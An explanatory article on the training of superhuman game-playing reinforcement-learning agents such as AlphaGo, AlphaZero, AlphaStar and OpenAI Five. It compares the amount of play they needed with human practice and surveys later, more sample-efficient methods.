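# Sample inefficiency, restricted games and brittleness in superhuman reinforcement-learning agents

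## The game-playing results of 2016 to 2019 and what was concluded from them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and changes slightly to do better next time. Researchers have used the method on games for decades. Between 2016 and 2019, two laboratories, DeepMind (a London company owned by Google) and OpenAI (in San Francisco), ran it on hundreds or thousands of processors at once. Their programs beat one of the best Go players in the world, a champion chess engine, and the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Many people took these results as evidence about scale, meaning the amount of computing and data used in training and the size of the model. They reasoned that if scale had achieved this much, more of it might produce general capability, which is competence across many tasks, including ones the system never trained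 on.

### Learning a game by playing it

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A program that plays this game needs a policy, which gives the probabilities of taking one counter and of taking two for every number of counters left. This policy fits in a small table, but a table for Go or Dota 2 would be impossibly large. Programs for those games instead use a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which turns what the program observes into probabilities for its possible actions.

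The policy starts random. The program gets a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and no other feedback. After each game, training makes the winner's moves slightly more probable and the loser's slightly less. A single game provides very little information, since the winner may have made bad moves too, but over thousands of games the winner plays the good moves more often, so their probabilities rise.

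In self-play, current or past copies of the policy play both sides, so the learner always has an opponent near its own strength. In a game where players take turns removing one or two counters and whoever takes the last one wins, the policy can learn the winning strategy without being shown it. It learns early to take both counters when two are left. From then on, leaving the opponent one or two counters loses, so the policy learns to leave three, after which the opponent has no good reply, and later to leave six.

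Tree search means looking ahead before choosing a move. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters, whoever takes the last counter wins, and four remain. If the player takes two, the opponent takes the other two and wins. If the player takes one, the opponent faces three, and either reply leaves one or two counters, which the player takes. A program can follow every line of this game to the end. It can't do that in Go, so DeepMind's Go programs used a selective method, Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position, favoring moves to which a neural network gives a high probability, moves that did well in earlier simulations, and moves it has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win from there, and the program adds the estimate to a running average for every move along the line.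 After hundreds or thousands of simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits. The number of visits per move is the usual measure of how much a program looks ahead.

### Go, chess and shogi

In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Computers had played it badly because the number of possible games is enormous and it is hard to judge from a half-finished board who is ahead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AlphaGo, a program that addressed both problems with neural networks. Its policy network chose which moves to consider, and its value network estimated who would win. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by reinforcement learning. Training the value network on 30 million games of self-play took a week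 on 50 GPUs (graphics processors, the standard hardware for neural networks), according to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*.

Google announced AlphaGo in January 2016, reporting 499 wins in 500 games against other Go programs and a 5–0 win behind closed doors over Fan Hui, the European champion. AlphaGo became famous that March, when it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul, losing only the fourth game. It ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, spread over many machines. A stronger version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

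All of these versions had started from human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, took the human games away. Their AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and had only the rules to go on. The idea was to make tree search the network's teacher. A search of 1,600 simulations usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so after each batch of self-play the training adjusts the network to match the search. Formally, it minimises

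l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1) and v is the network's forecast of it, so the first term penalizes bad forecasts. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the search's probabilities π. The last term keeps the parameters θ from growing too large. A better network improves the next round of searches, which give the network better training targets.

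After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, under the time controls of the Seoul match. A larger network, after 40 days and 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Zero needed only four TPUs to play, but training took far more hardware.

The same experiments also indicate how much of the program's strength came from search. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The bare network, playing its most probable move without lookahead, was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. A 200-point lead in Elo means winning about three games in four.

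Later in 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The settings were the same for all three games apart from the amount of random exploration. AlphaZero played against other programs because the best chess and shogi programs had already overtaken people. Each match had 100 games at one minute per move. Against Stockfish, a champion chess engine, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Against Elmo, the champion shogi program, it won 90 and lost 8. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40. In a further 1,200 chess games that started from twelve common human openings, it won 290 and lost 24, so the chess result did not depend on AlphaZero choosing openings that suited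 it.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of elapsed training time, with 5,000 TPUs generating the games and another 64 training the network. The full chess run took nine hours and used 44 million games. The word "general" in the paper's title applies to the training method, which DeepMind used for every game. DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so the network that plays chess can't play shogi. The method also relied on perfect knowledge of each game's rules for its search.

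### StarCraft II

In the board games, both players see everything and take turns. DeepMind next chose StarCraft II, a video game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. It is played in real time, with much of the map hidden. Players choose one of three races, each with its own units.

The first results appeared in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019). The program had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind described the matches as free of game restrictions. That was accurate for the rules, but the agents had trained for only one race against itself on one map, and TLO normally played a different race. They also read the positions of all visible units directly, without moving a camera around the map as a person must. MaNa later won an exhibition game against a prototype that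 had to use the camera and had trained for seven days. DeepMind ran the training for 14 days in all, with 16 TPUs for each agent, and the agents that played TLO had about a week less training than those that played MaNa.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a version, tested later that year, that met most of these complaints. It played all three races through a camera-like view, on maps chosen by the official matchmaking system, and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It played anonymously on the public online ladder, where its ratings put it above 99.8% of ranked human players. This is a different kind of result from beating a champion in a match. Because the program was anonymous, opponents could not study it and prepare a plan, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that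 their test does not directly measure how easily repeated play could exploit it.

DeepMind did try to guard against that danger in training, though. In plain self-play, an agent can cycle through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new strategy beating the last one but losing to an older one. DeepMind therefore trained a league of three main agents, one for each race, and nine "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Each of the twelve agents used 32 TPUs for 44 days. The Register (2019) estimated that all 384 chips would cost about $3.2 million at Google's list prices, which DeepMind presumably did not pay.

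AlphaStar's results suggest that computing power alone does not explain its success. Its agents started by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, and imitation alone placed them above 84% of players. In a smaller test on one map, agents that made full use of human data reached an Elo rating of 1,540, while agents trained without any reached 149.

### Dota 2

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for playing Dota 2, was the clearest case for scale. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy a structure in each other's base, and each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose around 20,000 actions per game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. It picked each action from thousands of possibilities while seeing only part of the map. It used no tree search and no human games. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes, and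 the final version of the network had about 159 million parameters.

The learning algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization, an existing method that pushes the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected and keeps each change small. Besides rewarding the agent for winning or losing, OpenAI added points for things like collecting resources and penalties for a hero's death, because these signals helped training a great deal.

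In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) reported that a system trained on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores had beaten amateur teams in a simplified version of Dota 2. That August, the system lost at The International, the game's annual world championship. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match with a pool of 17 heroes. It was the first program to beat the world champions of an esport.

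*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the run used 770±50 petaflop/s-days of computing. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second, so the total is roughly 7 × 10^22 operations. The training took 180 days, spread over ten months because OpenAI often stopped it, changed something and restarted.

Berner and colleagues acknowledge that beating the champions once "does not prove a broad understanding" of what human players might try, so OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 teams beat it at least once. OpenAI's count of wins includes 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, many of them probably because they were losing. Without those games, the win rate is still about 99%.

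### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI lost in August 2018 and won in April 2019. In its post about the victory, it attributed the difference to "a major change: 8x more training compute". The company was already using most of the project's computing on one model, so it could add more only by training for longer, and the program's experience grew from about 10,000 simulated years of play to about 45,000. The April version won 99.9% of its games against the August one.

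Besides using more computing, OpenAI had enlarged the network and moved to newer versions of the game since June 2018, so the comparison reflects all of these changes. Still, a 99.9% win rate shows a very large gap in skill, and much of it came from running the same algorithm for longer.

OpenAI concluded from its Dota 2 project that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale", and wrote that it had built its champion "without hitting any fundamental performance limits". This surprised the team, which had picked the game partly because it expected existing methods to fail there. Like most researchers in the field, the team had believed that such long games would require new ideas, because it is hard to learn from a reward that arrives thousands of steps after the action that earned it. One such idea was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program learns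 to break a long task into shorter ones.

In its June 2018 post, OpenAI said it hoped that a program able to master a complicated video game "will be highly general" and useful outside games. Berner and colleagues guessed more narrowly that the same methods can solve any continuous contest between two opposing teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of the contest can be simulated in parallel. Few everyday tasks meet that condition.

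Many people went further and inferred that the same kind of training, with more computing, should lead to general capability. They reasoned that existing algorithms, given enough computing, had climbed from amateur to champion level in games that looked more and more like the real world, without a conceptual breakthrough.

Critics pointed to four limits of these results, and the laboratories had conceded parts of some of them. The programs needed far more practice than any person gets, which OpenAI itself wrote could be impractical outside a game or simulation. Some of the games were cut-down versions of what people play, a point that Vinyals and colleagues made about OpenAI Five when they compared it with their own program. Critics also doubted that a program's skill would transfer if the game or its rules changed. The fourth limit is exploitability, meaning that a program can beat every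 strong player who tries to play well and still lose to a weaker one who looks only for its particular mistakes. OpenAI knew that this was true of its earlier bot for one-against-one Dota 2, but did not yet know whether it was true of OpenAI Five.

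## How much play the systems needed, and how that compares with a person

Sample efficiency is the skill an agent gains per unit of experience. If two agents reach the same level, the one that needed fewer games is more sample-efficient, even if its training took longer or used more computation. A laboratory can shorten training by running more games at once, without reducing the number of games the agent needs. The amount of computation depends on the size of the network and the amount of search as well as on the number of games.

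Silver and colleagues report that DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours of training to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, while AlphaZero, also self-taught, needed 8. But AlphaZero generated games much faster, using 5,000 chips to play 21 million in 34 hours, against AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million in 72. If both runs produced games at a steady rate, AlphaGo Zero had played about 2.5 million games when it passed that earlier version, and AlphaZero about 5 million. AlphaZero likely needed about twice as many games partly because AlphaGo Zero got more training data from each one. A Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight versions of each position. Silver and colleagues dropped this trick for AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi, because the rules of those games are not symmetric.

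Press accounts tended to treat different measures of efficiency as one. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* illustrated AlphaGo Zero's efficiency by comparing its 4.9 million training games with its predecessor's 30 million, and its 4 processing units with 48. The number of games measures sample efficiency, and a sixfold reduction is large. The processing units are those the programs used in matches, so their number doesn't measure the computing used in training. David Silver, the lead author, concluded that algorithms matter much more than data or computing, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion OpenAI later drew from Dota 2.

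OpenAI used more play to shorten training. Berner and colleagues tested the effect of using more play for each update of the network. Early in training, using eight times as much play per update cut the number of updates needed to reach a given skill by a factor of about 2.5, so the faster run used about three times as much play (8 ÷ 2.5) to reach the same point. They estimate that the extra play shortened a training run from five months to two.

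### What the published counts measure

DeepMind counted complete games of self-play for the board games. For the video games, the laboratories reported simulated years, meaning years of game time inside the simulator.

| Training run | Experience | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 4.9 million games | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 29 million games | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 34 hours |
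| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 9 hours |
| AlphaStar (January 2019), each agent | up to 200 years | 14 days |
| OpenAI Five, to August 2018 | about 10,000 years | 1.5 months |
| OpenAI Five, to April 2019 | about 45,000 years | 180 days within 10 months |

Someone who played ten games of Go every day for fifty years would finish about 180,000. AlphaGo Zero's short run had as many games as 27 such lifetimes, and AlphaZero's chess run had as many as about 240. These counts exclude the search AlphaZero did before every move in training, which took 800 simulations per move. If a chess game lasts about 80 moves, its 44 million games contain 3.5 billion moves and nearly 3 trillion simulations. Whether to count those simulations as experience is partly a matter of convention, since people also think ahead before moving, but on a far smaller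 scale.

The AlphaStar figure of 200 years comes from HEXUS, a technology news site that covered DeepMind's January 2019 announcement. At about ten minutes a game, that is roughly 10 million games. The agents that later reached Grandmaster level trained for three times as long, on twice as many chips each, so they probably played more.

AlphaStar's total of 200 years also omits the human games it learned from. Its later version imitated 971,000 of them, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes each. After imitation alone, the January version beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games, according to DeepMind (2019). The 200 years is therefore not directly comparable with the totals for programs that began with random moves.

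OpenAI Five began with random moves. In June 2018 it was playing 180 years of Dota 2 a day, but The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* put the daily total at 900 years. Both figures describe the same games, but the larger one counts the experience of each of the five heroes on a team separately. The hardware supports this reading. OpenAI ran its training games at about half normal speed, so playing 180 years in a day takes about 131,000 games at once, and OpenAI was using 128,000 CPU cores. In most training games the same network also played the opposing team, so the count could be doubled again.

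### 45,000 years against one career

OpenAI gives the average rate over the whole project as 250 years of play a day. Dividing 45,000 years by ten months gives only about 150. The two figures agree once one knows that OpenAI was training on only 180 days of those ten months:

45,000 years ÷ 180 days = 250 years of play per day of training

OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play come to about 394 million hours, or about 526 million games at 45 minutes each. A professional with 10,000 hours of practice has played about 13,000 games. OpenAI Five practised about 39,000 times as much as the professional, or nearly 200,000 times as much if each hero counts separately. The second ratio is arguably fairer, since a person controls one hero at a time.

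The ratio depends on how many hours count as a career. In an interview in The Verge Today's *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, estimated that becoming a professional takes 12,000 to 20,000 hours. On that estimate, OpenAI Five had 20,000 to 33,000 careers' worth of practice. He also said that the agents "play 100 human lifetimes of experience every single day". That figure fits his estimate only if a lifetime means the hours of practice needed to become a professional, since 180 years of play a day is about 1.6 million hours, or 79 to 131 times his estimate.

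The 45,000 years of play were more than the task required. OpenAI changed the game and the network about every two weeks, so the agent did much of its training on versions that were later replaced. After the agent beat OG, Berner and colleagues trained a second one, Rerun, from scratch on the final version. Rerun used about a fifth of the computing and won over 98% of its games against the champion agent. If its experience shrank in the same proportion, it needed about 9,000 years of play, still close to 8,000 times a professional's 10,000 hours. OpenAI could train Rerun only because it had learned from the first run which settings and which version of the game to use.

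### Why each game taught so little

OpenAI's learning method, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a batch of games that the current policy has just played to estimate which actions to encourage. Each update slightly changes how the policy plays, so the old batch no longer matches its behavior. Updating repeatedly on the same batch also risks overfitting to chance events in those games. The method therefore uses its data about once and then discards it.

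To test how much this mattered, Berner and colleagues cut the number of machines playing games by factors of two, four and eight. They kept the hardware that updates the network constant, so training had to use each sample several times. These runs were an eighth of Rerun's scale and covered roughly the first week of training. The team rated the agents on TrueSkill, a scale on which a random player scores 0, OpenAI's hand-written script about 105, and the version that beat OG 254.

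Using each sample two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning. The run with an eighth of the usual machines, which in practice used each sample about six times, stalled below 75 and never became competent. Doubling the number of machines playing helped a little. Training then used each sample 0.57 times on average, leaving at least four in ten unused, and this run eventually overtook all the others.

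Berner and colleagues measured speed in network updates, so the slowdown doesn't directly show how many games the agent needed. When the data are used twice, the agent plays half as much per update. If it then needs twice as many updates, it plays the same number of games to reach the same skill, and the second use of the data gives roughly no benefit. Berner and colleagues note that the experiment also used fewer machines, which played fewer games at once and so produced less varied data. That may explain some of the slowdown.

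The freshness of the training data mattered nearly as much. Early in the project, the machines sent their data only after a whole game, which could take two hours. By then the network had gone through thousands of small updates, and the old data were often "useless or destructive" for training. OpenAI switched to sending data about every 30 seconds of play. When Berner and colleagues deliberately delayed the data by about eight versions of the network, a few minutes in a run lasting months, learning slowed significantly.

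AlphaZero reused its data just as little. It trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, about 2.9 billion in all, while its chess games contained roughly 3.5 billion, so on average it learned from each position less than once.

Wasting experience was still the sensible choice for OpenAI, even though producing it took about 60% of the budget. About 30% of the spending on the run went on updating the network, 30% on the GPUs that chose moves in training games, 30% on the CPUs that ran the games, and 10% on overhead. (The published total of 770 petaflop/s-days covers only the updating, so it leaves out most of what the experience cost.) If OpenAI had halved the play and used every sample twice, it would have saved 30% a day, but training would have taken about twice as long, so reaching the same skill would have cost around 40% more. This estimate extends results from small, early runs to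 the whole project and is only a rough guide, but it explains why OpenAI had little reason to economise on games.

Needing so much play is a bigger problem where experience is slow or dangerous to collect, as in a hospital or on a motorway, because nobody can run 130,000 copies of either. PC Games Insider quotes Brockman saying that there is "no barrier" to what the approach can do, given a simulation that can run at a large enough scale. OpenAI's best evidence that the approach works beyond games is a robotic hand, which it trained entirely in simulation and which then turned a real block in its fingers. Even so, Berner and colleagues accept that their methods are wasteful with data and name better use of it as one of the major areas for future work. Later algorithms reuse data far more.

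OpenAI saved some practice by adding extra points to the reward. Its earlier one-against-one bot trained about ten times more slowly on wins and losses alone, and levelled off below the standard of the best bot. OpenAI Five also received positions and health as numbers, so it spent none of its 45,000 years of play learning to extract them from images.

### What people bring to a new game

Hours of practice are an imperfect comparison because no person starts Dota 2 without prior knowledge. Two studies tested how much this matters, using games small enough for people to learn in minutes or hours.

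*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman, 2017) compares a professional games tester with DQN, a DeepMind program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. The game was Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to gather blocks for an igloo and must finish it before time runs out. The person practised for two hours. DQN played for about 924 hours and went over each frame about eight times, but it scored less than a tenth of what the person did. Improved versions of DQN later came much closer to the person's score, but after two hours of play one of them was barely better than random.

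Frostbite was one of DQN's weak games, and Lake and colleagues chose it partly for that reason. On more than half of the 49 Atari games that DeepMind tried, DQN reached over 75% of the human tester's score. The choice of Frostbite therefore exaggerates the gap in final skill, but not the gap in experience, because DQN had the same 924 hours on each game it played well.

Lake and colleagues think people learn Frostbite fast because they already know a lot. Infants expect objects to persist and to move in continuous paths, and they treat other people as having goals. A new player who sees a small figure, some floating ice and a half-built igloo can guess most of the game. DQN has to learn even that the figure is an object from changes in the score.

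*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game. The researchers built a simple platform game and versions of it that worked the same way but looked different. Some versions replaced the recognisable pictures with plain blocks of colour. Others disguised which parts of the screen were objects, or made things of the same kind look unlike each other. People finished the original in about two minutes, but could take over twenty without the familiar cues. General expectations, such as that the screen contains objects and that similar-looking things behave alike, mattered more than knowing what a particular picture stood for.

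The tenfold slowdown probably understates how much prior knowledge helps people, because Dubey's players still knew that they were playing a game, that the keys moved a character, and that they had somewhere to reach. No experiment can remove that knowledge from an adult. But two minutes of a simple game is very different from a career in Dota 2, and even if prior knowledge made people a hundred times faster, most of a 39,000-fold gap would remain unexplained.

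### Evolution and childhood as a person's training

Defenders of the programs reply that the comparison leaves out what a person's brain gained before the first game. OpenAI Five started with random parameters, while a person who takes up Dota 2 at fifteen has a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years and childhood then trained. On this view, the 10,000 hours of play are a short final stage of learning, and a fair comparison would include the earlier stages.

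Counting childhood as practice still leaves a large gap between a person's experience and OpenAI Five's. Twenty years of life contain fewer than fourteen waking years, and 10,000 hours of Dota 2 add about one more. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play are 3,000 times that fifteen-year total, and most of the person's waking years had nothing to do with the game.

Evolution can easily account for as many years of experience as the agents needed, but it is unclear whether its contribution is comparable to training. Training sets the strengths of a network's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in under 800 megabytes, so it can't list the strengths of the roughly 100 trillion connections in an adult brain. It can specify how the brain is laid out, how it learns, and some initial expectations. For OpenAI Five, the closer parallel is the work of the engineers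 who chose the network, the learning method and the rewards, which isn't included in the simulated years of play. Still, if evolution found a much better learning method than ours, the critics are mostly right about current algorithms.

The reply is stronger if it also counts what people learn from others, which it usually leaves out. Silver and colleagues note that human knowledge of Go is the product of millions of games over thousands of years. A student gets the results from books and teachers, while AlphaGo Zero had to rediscover them, which also took millions of games. Dota 2 players learn from each other too. Watching OpenAI Five in 2018, the commentator known as Blitz recognised a way of trading one part of the map for another. He said he had learned it only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him about it.

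Human players of Dota 2 have together played more than OpenAI Five did. Berner and colleagues note that between 500,000 and a million people were playing at any moment from 2013 to 2019, so the community played at least 500,000 years every year, ignoring time spent in menus. OpenAI Five played 45,000 years of games, or 450,000 years if each game's ten heroes are counted separately. That is roughly what the community played in a year, so by this comparison the program doesn't look especially wasteful.

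But Blitz got his eight years' worth of insight from a conversation. People can explain what they have learned, and the listener can use it in the next game. OpenAI Five couldn't take advice, so it had to learn everything from wins, losses and small changes in the score, over a very large number of games. The community's total makes the program's total less surprising, but any one player still needs far less play to become good.

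Hours of practice are a poor test of whether brains have a better learning rule than Proximal Policy Optimization, because nobody can separate the rule from what evolution, childhood and other people supplied. But they are a good estimate of how much practice a person will need for the next skill, because early learning carries over to every later game. François Chollet, an AI researcher, made this difference in prior learning central to his distinction between intelligence and skill. Someone who knows chess brings to shogi the habit of looking ahead and a sense of what pieces are worth. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess and 24 million of shogi, and it began both from random moves.

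## How far the need for experience has fallen since 2019

The laboratories had little reason to limit how many games their agents played, so the practice totals from 2016 to 2019 may overstate how much experience reinforcement learning needs. Researchers have since tested this by training agents with far less computing power or with a small fixed allowance of play.

### Go on 27 GPUs

Facebook's ELF OpenGo reproduced AlphaZero's Go results using 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which also started from random moves and learned only from self-play. KataGo became stronger than ELF's final version after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years, about one-fiftieth of ELF's total. In a direct match with equal search, KataGo won 239 of 400 games.

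*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives 513 GPU-days (27 GPUs for 19 days) as the training KataGo needed to beat both ELF and Leela Zero, a public project modelled on AlphaZero. Wu claims less about Leela Zero, whose last networks were much stronger than ELF. He estimates that KataGo learned about ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero.

Some of the saving came from searching less. AlphaZero's network learns both to predict the winner and to choose moves. Each game has only one result, so predicting the winner benefits from many games, even if they are played with shallow searches. Choosing moves benefits from deep searches, because a shallow search rarely finds a better move than the network's first choice. AlphaZero used 800 simulations on every move. KataGo searches a random quarter of its moves deeply, with 600 simulations early in training and 1,000 later, and uses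 only 100, later 200, on the rest. This averages 225 simulations a move early in training and 400 later. KataGo trains only on the deeply searched moves.

KataGo also learns more from each result. If a player loses by misjudging one corner, the only feedback AlphaZero's network gets from the result is that the game was lost, and it needs many more games to learn why. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point, so a mistake about one corner produces a correction for that corner. It predicts the opponent's next move too, purely as an extra source of feedback.

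Global pooling changes the network itself. The networks in these programs pass information between neighbouring points, so information about one corner must go through many layers to reach another. With global pooling, KataGo computes averages and maximums over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. This matters in Go because some fights depend on threats elsewhere on the board.

Wu measured each change by removing it and training for about two days.

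| Change to AlphaZero's method | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 times as long |
| Global pooling | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| Varied search budgets | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the wasted tries from the training data | 1.25 times |

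The factors multiply to about 9. Wu suspects that this is too low because several changes helped more as training went on. He also attributes some of the remaining gap to engineering. The ownership targets and special inputs depend on knowledge of Go and account for a factor of about 2.6. The other four changes could apply to many games and account for about 3.6.

KataGo played 4.2 million games in training, a fifth of the number in AlphaZero's Go run but nearly as many as the 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's short run. The comparison is rough because the programs ended at different strengths, but it suggests that Wu greatly reduced the compute needed for self-play without greatly reducing the number of games. KataGo's total is still about 23 human lifetimes of daily play. Later KataGo networks trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about thirty times as many, and they still lose to policies trained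 specially to exploit them.

### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k test limits experience directly. An agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games, and since each step lasts four frames, that is about two hours of play. The games are ones that don't call for advanced exploration or memory, so the test leaves out some of the hardest. Researchers put the scores on a common scale:

score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

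A random player gets 0 and an average person gets 1, or 100%.

DeepMind's DQN, which needed 924 hours on Frostbite, reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96% across Atari games after that much play on each. SimPLe, an early program built for the two-hour allowance, learned to predict the game's next images and trained on its predictions. It reached a mean of 33% and a median of 14%, according to *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025).

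EfficientZero was the first program to beat the average person at Atari games within two hours of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that it scored a mean of 194.3% and a median of 109.0% of human performance. It came close to DQN's level using one five-hundredth of the data.

EfficientZero learns more from the same amount of play by building a model of the game. One network turns the screen into a list of numbers. Another takes this list and a possible action, then predicts the next list and the reward. The program can feed these predictions back in to look several steps ahead without playing them in the game. This lets it use the kind of tree search that AlphaZero could run only because it knew the rules. EfficientZero then trains its policy on the actions the search favors, so each real step supports many simulated ones.

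An earlier program, MuZero, already worked this way but needed a great deal of play. Ye and colleagues found three reasons and changed the method to address each:

- MuZero learned its model only from rewards, forecasts of future reward and search results, which provide little information when points are rare. EfficientZero also compares each predicted list with the list its network makes from the screen that really came next. This gives hundreds of numbers of feedback at every step, much as the ownership targets do in KataGo.
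- Errors build up as the model predicts further ahead. In Pong it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to name the frame on which the point will go. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next few steps, which is easier than predicting when each point arrives.
- Rewards in stored play came from an older and usually worse policy. EfficientZero uses its model to correct the estimates it takes from them.

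Results vary far more between games than the averages show. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) lists EfficientZero's score as 414 on Breakout, where a person scores 30.5, and 809 on Alien, where a person scores 7,128. Those are human-normalized scores of about 1,430% and 8%. Breakout alone accounts for about 55 of the 194 percentage points in the mean. EfficientZero beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games.

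### Going over the same play many times

*Bigger, Better, Faster* introduced BBF, which does without a search and beat the human score in 12 games. It relies on reusing data, the step that had ruined OpenAI's small Dota 2 runs. BBF can reuse data because it learns something different from a policy. It estimates Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, by moving the estimate towards

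r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The reward and the next situation in a stored step are facts about the game, and they stay true however much the policy changes. The batches that Proximal Policy Optimization uses, by contrast, go stale as the policy changes. (In practice BBF adds up several steps of reward before using its estimate, which brings back some dependence on the old policy.)

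DQN updates its network once every four steps, while BBF does best with eight updates per step, 32 times as many. DQN uses each frame about eight times, so if the batches are the same size, BBF uses each about 250 times. Reusing data this much makes overfitting more likely, and BBF counters it by periodically resetting part of the network and continually shrinking its parameters towards zero. It also learns to predict its own later representations of the game, which gives it feedback that doesn't depend on points.

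In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) extend BBF by training five networks together and averaging their estimates, which cancels some of the noise that comes from having so little data. This raised the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores, which games like Breakout can't distort, from 0.84 to 0.96, just short of the average person, but took 8.11 times the computing. Making a single BBF network about as large as the five combined took 14 times the computing and lowered the score to 0.72.

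This is a modest gain. The five-network agent beat BBF in 15 of 26 games. To save computing time, Feigenbaum and colleagues ran both agents at two updates per step, fewer than in BBF's best setting. They expect their agent to improve with more updates too, but they haven't shown that it would stay ahead of BBF.

Other agents use learned models without search. DreamerV3, which trains its policy on play generated by its model, reached a mean of 112% on Atari 100k. Newer agents of this type have reached 162% (TWISTER, from *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding*) and about 165% (*Simulus*, 2025). As of July 2025, though, the leader was a successor to EfficientZero that searches before every action, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025).

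DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, matters mainly because it uses one set of settings on very different tasks, from Atari to Minecraft. The two-hour allowance covers only the training run that researchers report, not the trial runs they use to choose settings, so a method that needs fresh tuning for each game uses far more than two hours of play. With DreamerV3, someone with a new task can skip much of that tuning, though each task still gets its own network, which learns from scratch.

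### Where play costs almost nothing

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid, mostly hidden from each other, and try to capture the opponent's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for it in seven days on four GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, and rewarded the agent only for winning. The agent did not imitate human games and played only against its current self.

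Between April and June 2026 the agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games on the public ladder, or 82.5%, and came first in all ten weekly standings. It has won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the community regards as its best ever. Against opponents rated 100 or above, a group near the top of the ladder, it won about 70%. The agent has a clear lead over people, but a much narrower one than OpenAI Five had with its 99% win rate. The two faced different fields, since OpenAI Five's opponents included anyone who signed up.

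The training was cheap, but it still used a great deal of play. Each round of training used about a million turns across the four GPUs, and the agent that went on the ladder had been through 38,000 rounds:

4 × 262,144 turns × 38,000 rounds ≈ 40 billion turns

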